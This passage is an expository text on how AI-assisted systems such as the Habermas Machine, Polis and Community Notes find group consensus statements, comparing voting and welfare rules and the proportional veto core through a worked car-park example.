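At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, a working group has "rough consensus" when it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated all of them. Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains the process. The chair asks who can't live with a proposal rather than who likes it best. Anyone who objects gives a reason, and the group either changes the proposal or explains why the reason doesn't justify a change.

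The number of people for and against a statement isn't enough to show whether it is agreeable to all. Resnick argues that a group may lack rough consensus even when a hundred people are in favour and five are against, if the five have found a problem that nobody has answered, and that it may have rough consensus with only five in favour if the hundred against turned up just to vote no.

Suppose a council wants to build flats on a car park. One resident writes that the flats would block daylight, but a survey shows that the shadow would fall only on the building's own yard. The council has answered that objection, even if the resident stays unhappy. Another resident points out that ambulances cross the car park to reach a surgery. That one objection should stop the draft statement until somebody deals with it. The Habermas Machine collects written critiques that could contain objections like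 these, but it then asks people to rank the revised drafts, and a draft can rank first without answering an objection that affects only one person.

The method suits engineers because many of their objections have answers that can be checked. But a resident may object just because they prefer a view of open sky, and no survey can refute that preference. The chair then has to decide whether the group has listened enough, and the council would be a poor choice of chair because the dispute is about its own land.

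### How often everyone agreed

Bakker and colleagues compared how often their full 2022 system and three simpler versions of it reached unanimity. They looked only at split rounds, in which at least one person initially disagreed with the rest about the position statement.

| System | Split rounds with a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with | Statements less divisive than the starting position |
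|---|---|---|
| Trained model, choosing the best of 16 drafts | 40.8% | 65.6% |
| Trained model, one draft | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Instructions and three examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Instructions only | 33.8% | 54.6% |

The full system's agreement rate of 40.8% is respectable for groups of five strangers answering political questions. But an untrained model with short instructions reached about a third, so most of the agreement didn't depend on the special training or on choosing among drafts. The confidence intervals for the full system (35.4% to 46.2%) and the untrained model (28.7% to 39.2%) also overlap. Perhaps many groups were less divided than their answers to a blunt question suggested, and would have agreed with almost any moderate paragraph.

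In the other 59% of split rounds, no statement from the full system got everyone to "somewhat agree" or higher. Each version had two chances per round, since it showed the group two statements and either could count.

The divisiveness figure sets a lower standard. If a group splits three to two on the starting position and four to one in favour of the statement, that counts as an improvement, even though one person still rejects the statement. The measure ignores neutral ratings, and the starting position was a blunt sentence such as "We should...", which is easy to improve on. About a third of the statements still failed to improve on it.

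These results come from very small groups, and unanimity gets harder as groups grow. If each of five people independently had an 84% chance of agreeing with a statement, all five would agree about 42% of the time. With thirty people, the chance would be about 0.5%. Real opinions aren't independent, so the drop would probably be less steep, but the council's thirty contributors are still unlikely to all agree as often as a group of five.

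### Why protecting the least satisfied person doesn't secure agreement

If unanimity is out of reach, a natural fallback is to choose the draft with the highest egalitarian welfare, which is the score of its least satisfied person. Blair and Larson defend this rule as a way to promote broadly acceptable statements, but it can select a statement that nobody agrees with. Suppose four people would rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 2 on the seven-point agreement scale, and another 4, 4, 3 and 3. The rule picks the second draft because its lowest score is 3 instead of 2, even though three people would have strongly agreed with the first.

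The scores are also predictions. When Bakker and colleagues had their system choose the statement whose lowest predicted score was highest, the least satisfied person's actual rating was no higher than when it chose by the average, and if anything slightly lower. They suspect that their system already raised the lowest ratings under either rule, which left little for the egalitarian rule to add.

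Blair and Larson tried to build the protection into the writing process. Their method writes a statement one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To represent a contributor, they give a language model that person's opinion and measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. They treat the likely tokens as ones the contributor would favour.

The simplest version of this method is greedy. At each step, it picks the token that is best for the least satisfied contributor. Suppose the text so far is "We believe the speed limit should be". The driver who is content with the limits is unlikely to say "lowered", and the person who wants them cut is unlikely to say "kept". Both can tolerate "reviewed", so the system writes that, and the statement takes no position. It never reaches "lowered near schools and kept on motorways", which both might have accepted, because that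 phrase starts with a word one of them dislikes. Blair and Larson call this hedging. To reduce it, they used one method that looks several tokens ahead before choosing and another, beam search, that develops several partial drafts side by side.

Neither method solved the problem on the question "Are we living in a golden age of democracy?" Two of the five contributors had answered yes, two had answered no, and one thought that most Western countries were doing comparatively well. The look-ahead method produced three long sentences that called the state of democracy "complex and multifaceted". Beam search produced the statement "We are not living in a golden age of democracy". On this question, beam search had the best average score for the least satisfied contributor, yet its statement contradicts two of the five people it was meant to represent.

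This can happen because the score measures how predictable a text is given someone's opinion, not whether they accept it. Blair and Larson compared the score with 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion. The correlation improved when the model had more of each person's opinion, but they describe it as "still somewhat low". In another test, the language model GPT-4.1 ranked statements on each contributor's behalf. Picking the best of 50 complete drafts beat both token-by-token methods on the worst rank assigned for any contributor. No contributors rated the new statements themselves.

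Writing a bland statement is more tempting when the group is larger. Beam search turned 41 opinions on how to improve Bowling Green and Warren County, Kentucky, into a call for affordable housing, public transport, mental-health resources, better roads and a welcoming community. It is hard to object to any of this, but a county official would not know from it what to fund first. Tessler and colleagues warn that simply seeking endorsement from larger groups might produce short, bland statements, although the Habermas Machine's statements for groups of up to five were informative.

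### Approval from every camp

Another response to the difficulty of unanimity is to seek approval from each camp and accept that some individuals will dissent. Polis, an online platform for large consultations, does this without writing any text of its own. Participants post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike, then scores each statement by multiplying the shares of each camp that agree with it:

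C = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ,

where p₁ is the share of the first camp that agrees, and so on. Christopher Small and colleagues, who set out the method in *Polis* (2021), also adjust the shares slightly so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme score.

Suppose one camp has 100 members and the other has 20. If 95 people in the large camp and 2 in the small one support a statement, it has 81% support overall but scores only 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095. A statement that 70% of each camp supports has less support overall but scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The formula therefore protects a small camp as well as a large one, but only if the software recognises it as a camp. It gives little protection to someone whose opinions fit no group well.

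Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, uses a related idea. Contributors propose notes that correct a post or add context, and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. By December 2025 they had submitted more than 2.2 million notes, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). X doesn't assign the raters to fixed camps. Its algorithm learns from past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and models each rating as

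r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is the overall average rating and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. As *Request a Note* (2025) explains, iₙ captures how broadly raters find the note useful, and fₙ how far it polarises them. The term fᵤfₙ is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one side likes a note, their shared viewpoint explains the ratings, so iₙ stays low. It rises when people who usually disagree like the same note, because viewpoint can't explain their ratings. X displays a note when iₙ reaches about 0.4.

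*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that raters had reached consensus on only 11.5% of notes, although some of the rest had never received the five ratings they needed to be considered.

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tried to rescue some of the failed notes by having a language model combine them. One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if voters re-elected him. One proposed note pointed out that he had no authority to do so, another began "He's not going to do it", and a third reported a plan to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The combined note, or Supernote, said that Biden lacked the authority and described the credit-report plan, but left out the jibe.

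The method resembles the Habermas Machine's. It starts with 100 candidates, and a predictor estimates how a random jury of past raters would rate each one. The predictor uses two numbers from each rater's history, one for generosity and one for viewpoint, instead of a written opinion. The Community Notes algorithm then combines the predicted ratings. Automatic checks reject drafts that express opinions, add new links or exceed 280 characters.

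De and colleagues compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts. Their 42 American participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a smaller follow-up, Supernotes beat randomly chosen candidates from the same language model 61.5% of the time, so both combining the notes and predicting the ratings helped.

On X's own scale, however, the Supernotes averaged 0.32 and the existing notes 0.24, both below the threshold for display. De and colleagues had included only posts whose Supernote they predicted would score above 0.4, so their predictions seem to have been too optimistic. The scores are rough because each note had only about five ratings, but they show that a text can win three comparisons in four and still fall short of agreement across camps.

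X now relies heavily on AI to write Community Notes, though users' ratings still determine which notes appear. Since September 2025, developers have been able to submit AI-written notes through a public interface. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the largest of these AI writers, the Community Writer, produces 52% of the notes that raters find helpful and X shows widely. They work on Community Notes, so this is the programme's own figure. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* describes a version X has tested in which a user asks for a note, AI drafts it, and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions.

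Drafting notes faster doesn't make the two sides agree on them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) warns that many accurate but politically sensitive notes never appear because they can't win support from both sides. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, saw this happen to an AI writer she built for the 2026 US midterms. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, she describes a false claim that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Contributors and AI writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, and when she checked, about 2% had reached helpful status.

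One camp's rejection is a stronger reason to withhold a group statement than a factual note. If opponents of the flats reject a paragraph about what residents want, the council has a good reason not to publish it in their name. But a note about whether a politician was in hospital may be true even if one party's supporters reject it, and it isn't written on their behalf. Requiring their approval may increase trust in the notes that are displayed, but it also keeps readers from seeing some accurate ones.

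The need for broad agreement also affects what the AI writers choose to write about. X restricts writers whose notes too rarely reach helpful status, so DiResta's bot began covering health to raise its output. Its notes on the causes of body odour did well with raters, but those on COVID vaccine safety had a very negative reception.

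## How the rule for combining preferences picks the text

Suppose A to E, five of the residents who wrote about the car park, score four candidate statements from 1 to 10. X gives the majority's view, that the council should not build on the site. Y says the council should not build unless it replaces every parking space. W says the council should build a smaller block if it replaces the parking. Z says the site should serve the whole community.

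| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X (majority's text) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Y (qualified) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 8,192 | 2 |
| W (more qualified) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.4 | 9,604 | 4 |
| Z (bland) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 3,125 | 5 |

The mean picks Y, the product of the scores picks W, and the minimum picks Z. The Schulze method, which uses only each person's ranking of the candidates, picks X, because A, B and C rank X first and so it wins every pairwise vote 3 to 2. The choice of rule therefore decides which of the four texts goes out in the group's name, and the residents will probably never see the line of code that sets it.

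### Whose dissatisfaction matters

The mean gives every point the same weight, no matter who gets it or how satisfied they already are. Choosing Y over W takes two points from E, who was already the least satisfied, and gives one point to each of the other four people, so the total rises by two.

The product depends on proportional changes in people's scores. Choosing Y over W halves E's score and raises each of the other four by a seventh. Those four increases together multiply the product by about 1.7, too little to offset the halving, so W wins. The rule therefore gives low scorers extra weight, although large enough gains for other people can still outweigh a low scorer's loss.

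Under the minimum, only the lowest score counts. Choosing Z over W gives E one point and takes two from everyone else. The minimum still selects Z, and would do so even if 400 people lost two points each.

The Schulze method counts how many people are on each side and ignores how strongly they feel. When D and E give X a 1, that counts only as two votes against it, so X would have won by the same margin if they had thought it only slightly worse than the other drafts. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call the method "inherently majoritarian" and doubt that it suits a search for common ground. They propose a test called the proportional veto core, which only Y passes in this example.

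The winner depends on the voting rule as well as the rankings. X wins under Schulze because that method decides by pairwise majorities, and the same three people are the majority every time. The Borda count, an older rule that also uses rankings, awards points instead. With four candidates, it gives three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Under this rule, Y wins with 10 points, ahead of X with 9, W with 7 and Z with 4.

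### One formula for the mean, the product and the minimum

Bakker and colleagues used a formula that includes all three score-based rules as special cases:

V(α) = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where u₁ to uₙ are the scores that n people give a candidate, and α, which is zero or more, is the degree of inequality aversion. When α is 0, the formula is the ordinary mean. When α is 1, the exponent on the right would require dividing by zero, so the nth root of the product takes the formula's place and ranks the candidates exactly as the product does. As α grows without limit, V approaches the lowest score.

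| α | X | Y | W | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 6.40 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 5.00 | Y |
| 1 (product) | 3.98 | 6.06 | 6.26 | 5.00 | W |
| 2 | 2.17 | 5.00 | 6.09 | 5.00 | W |
| 5 | 1.26 | 2.98 | 5.47 | 5.00 | W |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.39 | 4.77 | 5.00 | Z |
| No limit (minimum) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Z |

The rule picks Y until α reaches about 0.73, W from there to about 7.8, and Z above that. It could pick X only if α were negative, which would reward unequal scores.

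The parameter α sets how much more a gain matters when it goes to someone who is worse off. A small gain for a person at 4 counts (7/4)^α times as much as the same gain for a person at 7. That is 1.75 times as much when α is 1, about 16 times when α is 5, and about 80 times when α is 7.8, where the choice switches from W to Z. Most people have no opinion about the right value of α, but they may well have an opinion about whether to take two points from each of four people to give one point to a fifth. Anyone who thinks that is a bad exchange would want an α below 7.8. Two residents who prefer α values of 1 and 5 don't need to settle their disagreement, because both values select W.

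According to Bakker and colleagues, any welfare function that meets six desirable axioms belongs to this family. While collecting training data, they drew α at random for each selection so that the agreement predictor would learn from statements selected under many different rules. A builder could then change the rule without retraining anything.

### Comparing one person's score with another's

Every rule in the family assumes that E's score of 4 can be compared with A's 7. Bakker and colleagues say they assume "for simplicity" that scores are comparable between people and that the size of a gap between scores is meaningful.

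Suppose E scores harshly, giving a 5 where an equally contented neighbour would give a 9. Adding 4 to all of E's scores corrects for this. The minimum now picks W, whose lowest score is 7, instead of Z, and the product picks Y instead of W. The mean still picks Y, because every candidate's average rises by the same 0.8. The Schulze method still picks X, because E's ranking hasn't changed.

The mean is vulnerable to another kind of difference, in how much a point means to each person. If E used only a narrow part of the scale and felt strongly about small differences, each of E's points might stand for three of anyone else's. Tripling E's scores to correct for this would change the candidate with the highest mean from Y to W. It would not change which candidate has the highest product, because every candidate's product would triple.

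Economists and philosophers studied this problem long before language models wrote consensus statements. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts the economist John Harsanyi with the philosopher John Rawls. Both asked which rule rational people would accept if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society, and each thought that everyone would agree on the answer. Harsanyi concluded that they would add up everyone's welfare, which requires comparing the size of one person's gain with another's. Rawls concluded that they would give priority to the worst-off person, which requires only knowing who that is. Rawls's rule needs less information, but the example of the harsh marker shows that even that can be hard to get from a set of scores.

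In the 2022 system, the scores come from the agreement predictor, whose training makes them even harder to compare between people. The predictor learned only to predict which of two statements the same person preferred. Adding ten points to all of E's predicted scores would not change any of those predictions. The training therefore did nothing directly to put E's scores on the same level as A's, but the minimum depends on those levels.

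Training also discarded much of the information about how strongly people felt. Whether someone had rated two statements two points apart or six, the predictor learned only which one they preferred. A large gap between two predicted scores may therefore reflect the predictor's confidence about which statement E would prefer, rather than how much E would care. These problems follow from the method, but they don't show how large the resulting errors were.

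### What exaggeration can win

Even when scores are comparable, the residents have to score honestly. If the five residents submitted their own scores and the council used the mean, honest scoring would select Y. A rates Y 8 but prefers X, and by giving X a 10 and everything else a 1, A can lower Y's mean to 5.4 and make X win. E can do the same for W. If only E exaggerates, giving W a 10, W overtakes Y. If both exaggerate, X and W tie at 6.4, while Y, which has the highest mean when everyone scores honestly, falls to 5.2.

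The minimum rule is even easier to exploit. A, who would get only a 5 from Z, gives both W and Z a 1. The lowest scores are now 2 for Y and 1 for each of the others, so Y wins. A moves from a 5 to an 8, while E, who really is dissatisfied, drops from a 5 to a 2, even though the rule is designed to protect the least satisfied person.

Rankings limit this because A can't put Y lower than last, but they don't eliminate the incentive. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule allows any of three or more candidates to win, either one person always decides the result or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking.

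*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine makes its first selection by inferring people's preferences instead of asking for them. A resident who wanted extra influence would have to exaggerate in the written opinion, perhaps by threatening to leave town if the council builds a single flat. If the rule used the mean, such a threat could drag down the predicted scores of every draft that allows building, but with rankings it can only change the resident's predicted order of the drafts. Tessler and colleagues give this risk as one reason for using rankings, though they don't claim that participants in their experiments tried to cheat.

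### Why the Habermas Machine uses this kind of ranking

People can exaggerate their scores, and one person's scores are hard to compare with another's. Both are reasons to use some ranking method. The builders chose this one because it has a property called independence of clones. Tessler and colleagues say in the 2024 study that this property stops very similar candidates from splitting the vote.

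A language model that drafts 16 statements from the same opinions will often write several with nearly the same meaning. Suppose three of them are versions of X, and each person votes for one favourite. If A, B and C each prefer a different version, each version gets one vote, as do Y (from D) and Z (from E), so the majority's text ties with the bland one. Under the Schulze method, all three versions still beat Y, W and Z by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. Near-duplicates don't affect averaging either, because a draft's average doesn't depend on the other drafts. They are therefore a reason to prefer Schulze to some other ranking rules, but not to prefer rankings to scores.

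The Schulze method can also pick a winner when no draft beats all the others. Suppose nine people compare drafts P, Q and R. P beats Q by 7 to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. The method looks for chains of victories and measures each chain's strength by the lowest winning vote in it. P beats Q with 7 votes and Q beats R with 6, so P's chain to R has a strength of 6. R's direct victory over P has a strength of 5. P therefore ranks ahead of R, and it wins overall.

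If Q had never been written, R would have beaten P by 5 to 4. A losing draft can therefore decide which of the others wins, which cannot happen when the rule compares averages and people's scores stay the same. Losing drafts may matter in this way on Habermolt, the website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Low and colleagues have the agents write the candidate statements. The site ranks these statements again whenever a user edits an opinion, so its consensus statement is only the current winner.

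Chooi and colleagues argue that independence of clones can do harm. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, because the 99 neutral statements count as a single rival. They would rather give the number of neutral statements some weight, since an insult that the model produces once in a hundred drafts is a fringe position. They also point out that the guarantee covers only exact clones, which every voter treats alike, so two paraphrases that one person ranks far apart can still affect the result.

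According to Chooi and colleagues, each of the four statements that participants ranked in the experiments had already won a simulated election among 16 drafts. If every batch of 16 contained a draft like X, the five residents would see four versions of the majority's text, and Y and W would be eliminated before the residents voted. In practice, some batches may not contain such a draft, but D and E have no assurance of that.

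A builder can avoid stating any rule by asking a language model to choose. One selector in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* prompts a model to choose the statement that is "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives". That description could fit Y or W, and a charitable reader might accept Z. Whichever one the model picks, E would find it hard to learn how much E's dissatisfaction had counted.

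### An experiment in which the rule made no difference

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule affects real people as it does A to E. Their system selected statements using the mean, the product and the minimum, and participants rated them. If the rules worked as intended, the statements selected by the mean should have had the highest average ratings, those selected by the product the highest product of ratings, and those selected by the minimum the highest minimum ratings.

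None of the three showed the expected advantage. Only one comparison between rules was statistically significant, and its result was the opposite of what was expected, with the least satisfied person better off under the mean than under the minimum. Bakker and colleagues say they can't conclude from these results that changing the rule changes the system's behaviour.

Some evidence supports their suspicion that selecting by the mean was already helping the least satisfied members. In the main evaluation, the system that selected by the mean also beat all three simpler versions on the lowest rating in each group. If a draft that rates well on average usually rates well with its harshest critic too, the different rules will often pick the same draft.

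Another possibility is that the 16 drafts barely differed, since the same model wrote them all from the same opinions. If the system had produced only versions of W, and the clearest one scored a point higher with all five people, every rule would have picked that version. The rules pick different statements for the car park because X, Y, W and Z please different people, but a model trained to imitate highly rated statements may seldom produce anything as one-sided as X or as empty as Z. Many groups may also have agreed from the start, as about half did in the main evaluation, which would leave no minority for the rules to treat differently.

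Errors in the predicted scores could explain the comparison that went the wrong way, which neither of these explanations does. Averaging five estimates partly cancels their errors, but the minimum depends on a single estimate, which may be the lowest only because of a prediction error. The problem of levels adds to this, because if the predictor gives every text a low score for someone with E's writing style, the system will keep favoring text that suits E and overlook the person who is actually least satisfied.

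The two explanations call for different fixes, so a builder would need to know which is right. It would help to count how often the three rules pick different drafts from the same 16. If the rules nearly always agree, the drafting model needs to produce more varied drafts. If they often disagree and people's ratings still come out the same, the problem is more likely in the predictor.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call the combination rule a "transparent lever" for controlling how a system weighs perspectives, and suggest that adjusting it could amplify minority voices. Anyone can read the formula, but a council that switched to the minimum and said this protected its minority would be claiming an effect that researchers looked for in the 2022 experiment and didn't find. Removing the Habermas Machine's simulated election did make a large difference, which shows that selecting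 drafts by predicted preferences helps, but not that one formula serves D and E better than another.

### Raising the lowest score while writing

All of these rules choose among finished drafts. The minimum rule picks Z partly because no draft gives E a 6. Blair and Larson apply the minimum while the text is still being written, so the search for a statement E can accept isn't limited to a few complete drafts.

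Whenever their system adds a token, contributor i receives a reward,

rᵢ = β log πᵢ(a | s),

where s is the text so far, a is the new token, πᵢ is the probability that a language model with contributor i's opinion in front of it gives that token, and β is a positive constant. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the rewards are really penalties: small for a token the contributor's model expected and large for one it didn't. Adding them up over the whole text gives each contributor a total, and the lowest total is the text's score.

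This works only if the penalties apply to the words that matter. Blair and Larson checked this by swapping single words in short texts. When they told the model that it was morning for a user about to eat, its probabilities changed most where "pancakes" replaced "spaghetti". For a user who favoured stricter gun control, the largest change was at the choice between "less" and "more" strict background checks.

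Choosing the best token for the least satisfied person at every step tends to produce hedging, as with the speed limit that "should be reviewed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contented driver and a campaigner for lower limits each give "reviewed" a probability of 0.3, while the driver gives "lowered" 0.05 and the campaigner gives it 0.6. The rule picks "reviewed" because its lowest probability is 0.3, compared with 0.05 for "lowered". Looking ahead can help.

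When the system looks two words ahead, the best word after "reviewed" is "regularly". The driver and the campaigner both give it a probability of 0.1, so the phrase has a probability of 0.03 for each of them. After "lowered", the driver gives "near" a probability of 0.8, expecting schools to follow, and the campaigner gives it 0.7. That phrase has a probability of 0.04 for the driver and 0.42 for the campaigner. The lower of these, 0.04, is higher than 0.03, so the system writes "lowered" and then looks ahead again from that word. In the main experiment, Blair and Larson looked four tokens ahead with two options at each step, which makes 16 possible continuations.

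Beam search instead postpones the decision by keeping four partial drafts at once. It extends each with several possible tokens, scores every result by its least satisfied contributor, and keeps the best four. This allows a draft with an awkward opening to remain for a while if it soon improves. In further tests, keeping eight drafts gave worse results than keeping four on all three measures. Blair and Larson suggest this is likely because the method judges drafts on their unfinished text and so discards promising ones too early.

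The comparison of methods used perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A model that gave every token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity was calculated separately for each contributor, and the reported figure is the highest, which belongs to the person the statement suits least, so lower is better. All three questions came from the Habermas Machine's published data.

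| Method | Democracy | Ties to Europe | Animals for food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.22 | 2.66 | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.29 | 3.83 | 4.43 | 4.18 |
| Best of 4 complete drafts (best-of-N) | 8.57 | 6.70 | 3.77 | 6.35 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 10.58 | 10.39 | 8.03 | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine's statement | 17.18 | 15.71 | 14.18 | 15.69 |

The prompted Habermas Machine follows the original's procedure with an untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also wrote the contributors' critiques. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. As Blair and Larson note, Chinchilla wrote the original statements, and Llama may assign them low probability just because it would have worded them differently.

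Beam search has the best score in every column by a clear margin, but there were only three questions, and only the one about democracy divided its group. All five contributors wanted closer ties to Europe, and all four asked about eating animals thought it acceptable, though some wanted better conditions on farms. So on those two questions, even the least satisfied contributor agreed with the main point. On the democracy question, where a minority needed protecting, beam search achieved its low perplexity with a sentence that contradicted two of the five contributors.

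The measure also favours methods that search for statements that score well on it. Llama wrote the statements, guided the search and graded the results. In a further experiment, Blair and Larson had another model, Gemma 2 9B, write the statements, and both models grade them. Lower scores are better. By Gemma's own grading, beam search scored 7.84, slightly behind the best of 50 complete drafts at 7.43. By Llama's grading, it scored 10.16, behind even the best of five complete drafts at 7.67. It still beat the prompted Habermas Machine, at 12.48, but lost much of its advantage.

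The Habermas Machine's poor results also don't prove that it serves minorities badly. Its perplexity, as graded by Gemma, was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with 50. This is to be expected, because the system selects by simulated election and never tries to reduce perplexity. Finding out whether E would be happier with the beam-search text would require showing E both texts and asking.

Blair and Larson object that earlier systems leave the language model free to decide which statements are possible. Their own method reduces that freedom, but a base model given everyone's opinions still proposes the tokens that the search may consider. If it never proposes "lowered", the campaigner's preference for the word has no effect, even under a rule that protects the least satisfied person. Both searches also leave most of the possible texts unexamined, so the result may fall well short of the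 best available statement for the least satisfied person. Blair and Larson prove no limit on this shortfall for a single statement. Their formal guarantee of fairness applies only when the system draws a statement from a carefully weighted lottery.

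## What protection a minority can claim

The Schulze method can select a text that D and E both give the lowest possible score, while the minimum lets one person override any number of others. In *The Proportional Veto Principle* (1981), the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a middle course, in which any part of a group should be able to rule out some options, and larger parts should be able to rule out more. Chooi and colleagues apply this principle to statements that a language model writes.

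### Blocking power in proportion to size

In this theory, a coalition is any subset of the group. Its members need only share a preference, without meeting or organising. A coalition that makes up 30% of the group can exclude a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set contains more than 70% of the alternatives. A coalition of 60% needs to agree on just over 40%.

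In symbols, take n people and m statements. A coalition T blocks statement a if there is a set S such that every member of T prefers every statement in S to a, and

|S| / m > 1 − |T| / n,

where |S| is the number of statements in the set and |T| the number of people in the coalition. The statements that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that there is always at least one. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists earlier applications of the idea, including choosing sites for wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel.

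With small numbers, it is easier to count how many statements each coalition can strike. For five people and four statements, Moulin's formula lets one person strike none, two people strike one, three people strike two, and four or five people strike three. D and E both rank X, the majority's text, last, so they strike it. A, B and C rank the bland Z last and the more qualified W just above it, so they strike both, which leaves Y.

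The inequality gives the same result. Two people in five can block a text if they both prefer more than 60% of the list to it. D and E can therefore block X, because they prefer the other three texts, which are 75% of the list. Four people in five need more than 20%, so A, B, C and D can block W, because they all prefer Y, which is 25% of the list. The same four can block Z, because they prefer both Y and W to it. Nobody can block Y, because A, B and C prefer only X to it and only E prefers W or Z to it.

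D's favourite is Y and E's is Z, but they didn't have to agree on a replacement for X because both ranked it last. However, people who dislike a text for opposite reasons may have no joint power. If some residents reject a draft for 40 flats because they want 100, and others because they want a park, there may be no alternative that both groups prefer.

### What E gets from the veto

Y is the only text in the core, but E scores it 2 out of 10 and would have given W a 4 and Z a 5. Because E is only a fifth of the group, it would have to prefer more than 80% of the alternatives to Y to block it, and it prefers only half of them.

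A, B, C and D block W only because they prefer Y, even though each of them scores W 7. The veto depends on comparisons between texts, so a coalition can block a text its members would happily sign, but can't block one they detest if most of the alternatives are just as bad.

Giving a minority its fair share of blocking power therefore doesn't guarantee a text that is agreeable to all. Under Scanlon's test, E's complaint about Y would count fully even if nobody shared it, and the test would require comparing it with the complaints that A to D could make about W. Under the proportional veto, a complaint has no effect until enough people share it. If the council published Y, it could truthfully say that no coalition had lost the influence its size entitled it to, but it couldn't truthfully include E in the statement's "we".

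D and E gain certainty. As two people in five, they can keep any of these four texts from winning if they both put it last, whatever scores A, B and C give and however strongly those three feel.

### Texts that nobody has written yet

Moulin's condition counts the statements on a list, but a language model can go on writing new ones indefinitely. Chooi and colleagues replace the count with a probability. If μ(S) is the probability that the model's next draft falls in the set S, a coalition blocks a statement when its members all prefer everything in S and

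μ(S) > 1 − |T| / n + ε.

The small tolerance ε is subtracted from a coalition's size, so with ε at 0.05, a coalition of 30% has the blocking power of 25%. Without this deduction, there may be no acceptable statement, because every text could have a slightly better version that everybody prefers, and the whole group could then block each text in favour of the next. The deduction means the whole group can block a text only if more than a share ε of the model's drafts are better.

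This also gives each statement a score, called its critical ε, which is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition blocks it. The best possible score is 0. If the model is equally likely to write each of the four texts, the scores for the car park are as follows.

| Statement | Strongest objection | Critical ε |
|---|---|---|
| Y (qualified) | None that is large enough | 0 |
| W (more qualified) | A, B and C prefer X and Y | 0.10 |
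| X (majority's text) | D and E prefer the other three | 0.15 |
| Z (bland) | A, B and C prefer the other three | 0.35 |

The score for X, for example, is 75% of the texts plus 40% of the people, minus 100%. The bland text does worst by a wide margin, although the minimum rule selected it. A search for statements with a low critical ε would not lead to "the site should serve the whole community" as long as most people wanted something more definite.

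### Striking out drafts until one is left

Working out the core exactly requires everyone's ranking of every text. For larger groups, Chooi and colleagues give a simpler procedure based on samples:

1. The model writes a large number of drafts.
2. Someone picks a person at random, who strikes out their least favourite draft.
3. Another random pick, possibly of the same person, removes another draft, and this continues until one is left.

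No coalition among the people picked can block the last draft, because each member used every turn to strike a draft they liked less than that one. Suppose there were 100 drafts and a coalition made 30 of the 99 strikes. Its members can't all prefer any of those 30 drafts to the last one. Leaving out the last draft too, there are at most 69 drafts they could all prefer, and they would need about 70 to block it.

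With only a few drafts, the result depends heavily on who is picked. If the five residents used this method on their four texts, Y would win about 59% of the time, X 22%, W 18% and Z 2%. X wins whenever all three picks are A, B or C. A group this small should check the core directly, or use a related method called veto by consumption, in which everyone wears down their least favourite remaining text at the same time. Here, that method always selects Y.

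For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the paper's formula requires about 10,800 drafts and one fewer strike than drafts. The formula doesn't include population size, so these numbers are the same for a town as for a country. Similarly, an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as informative for a large country as for a small one. The veto core looks much harder to sample, because each extra person doubles the number of possible coalitions, and no sample could represent all of them accurately.

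The proof avoids this problem. If a draft ought to lose, at least one coalition blocks it in the full population, and the sample has to represent only that coalition and the drafts it prefers. If each one's share in the sample falls short of its true share by no more than a quarter of ε, the coalition can still block the draft there. The procedure therefore needs to represent one coalition accurately for each draft, however many people live in the town.

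No resident will read 10,800 drafts to find the worst. People could compare two drafts at a time instead, but the whole procedure would take about 58 million comparisons. In practice, an agreement predictor would have to strike drafts for them, so the guarantee would cover the residents' predicted preferences, which may be wrong. But these figures are for the worst case, and a much smaller sample may often be enough.

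### Why a good draft is easier to write than to recognise

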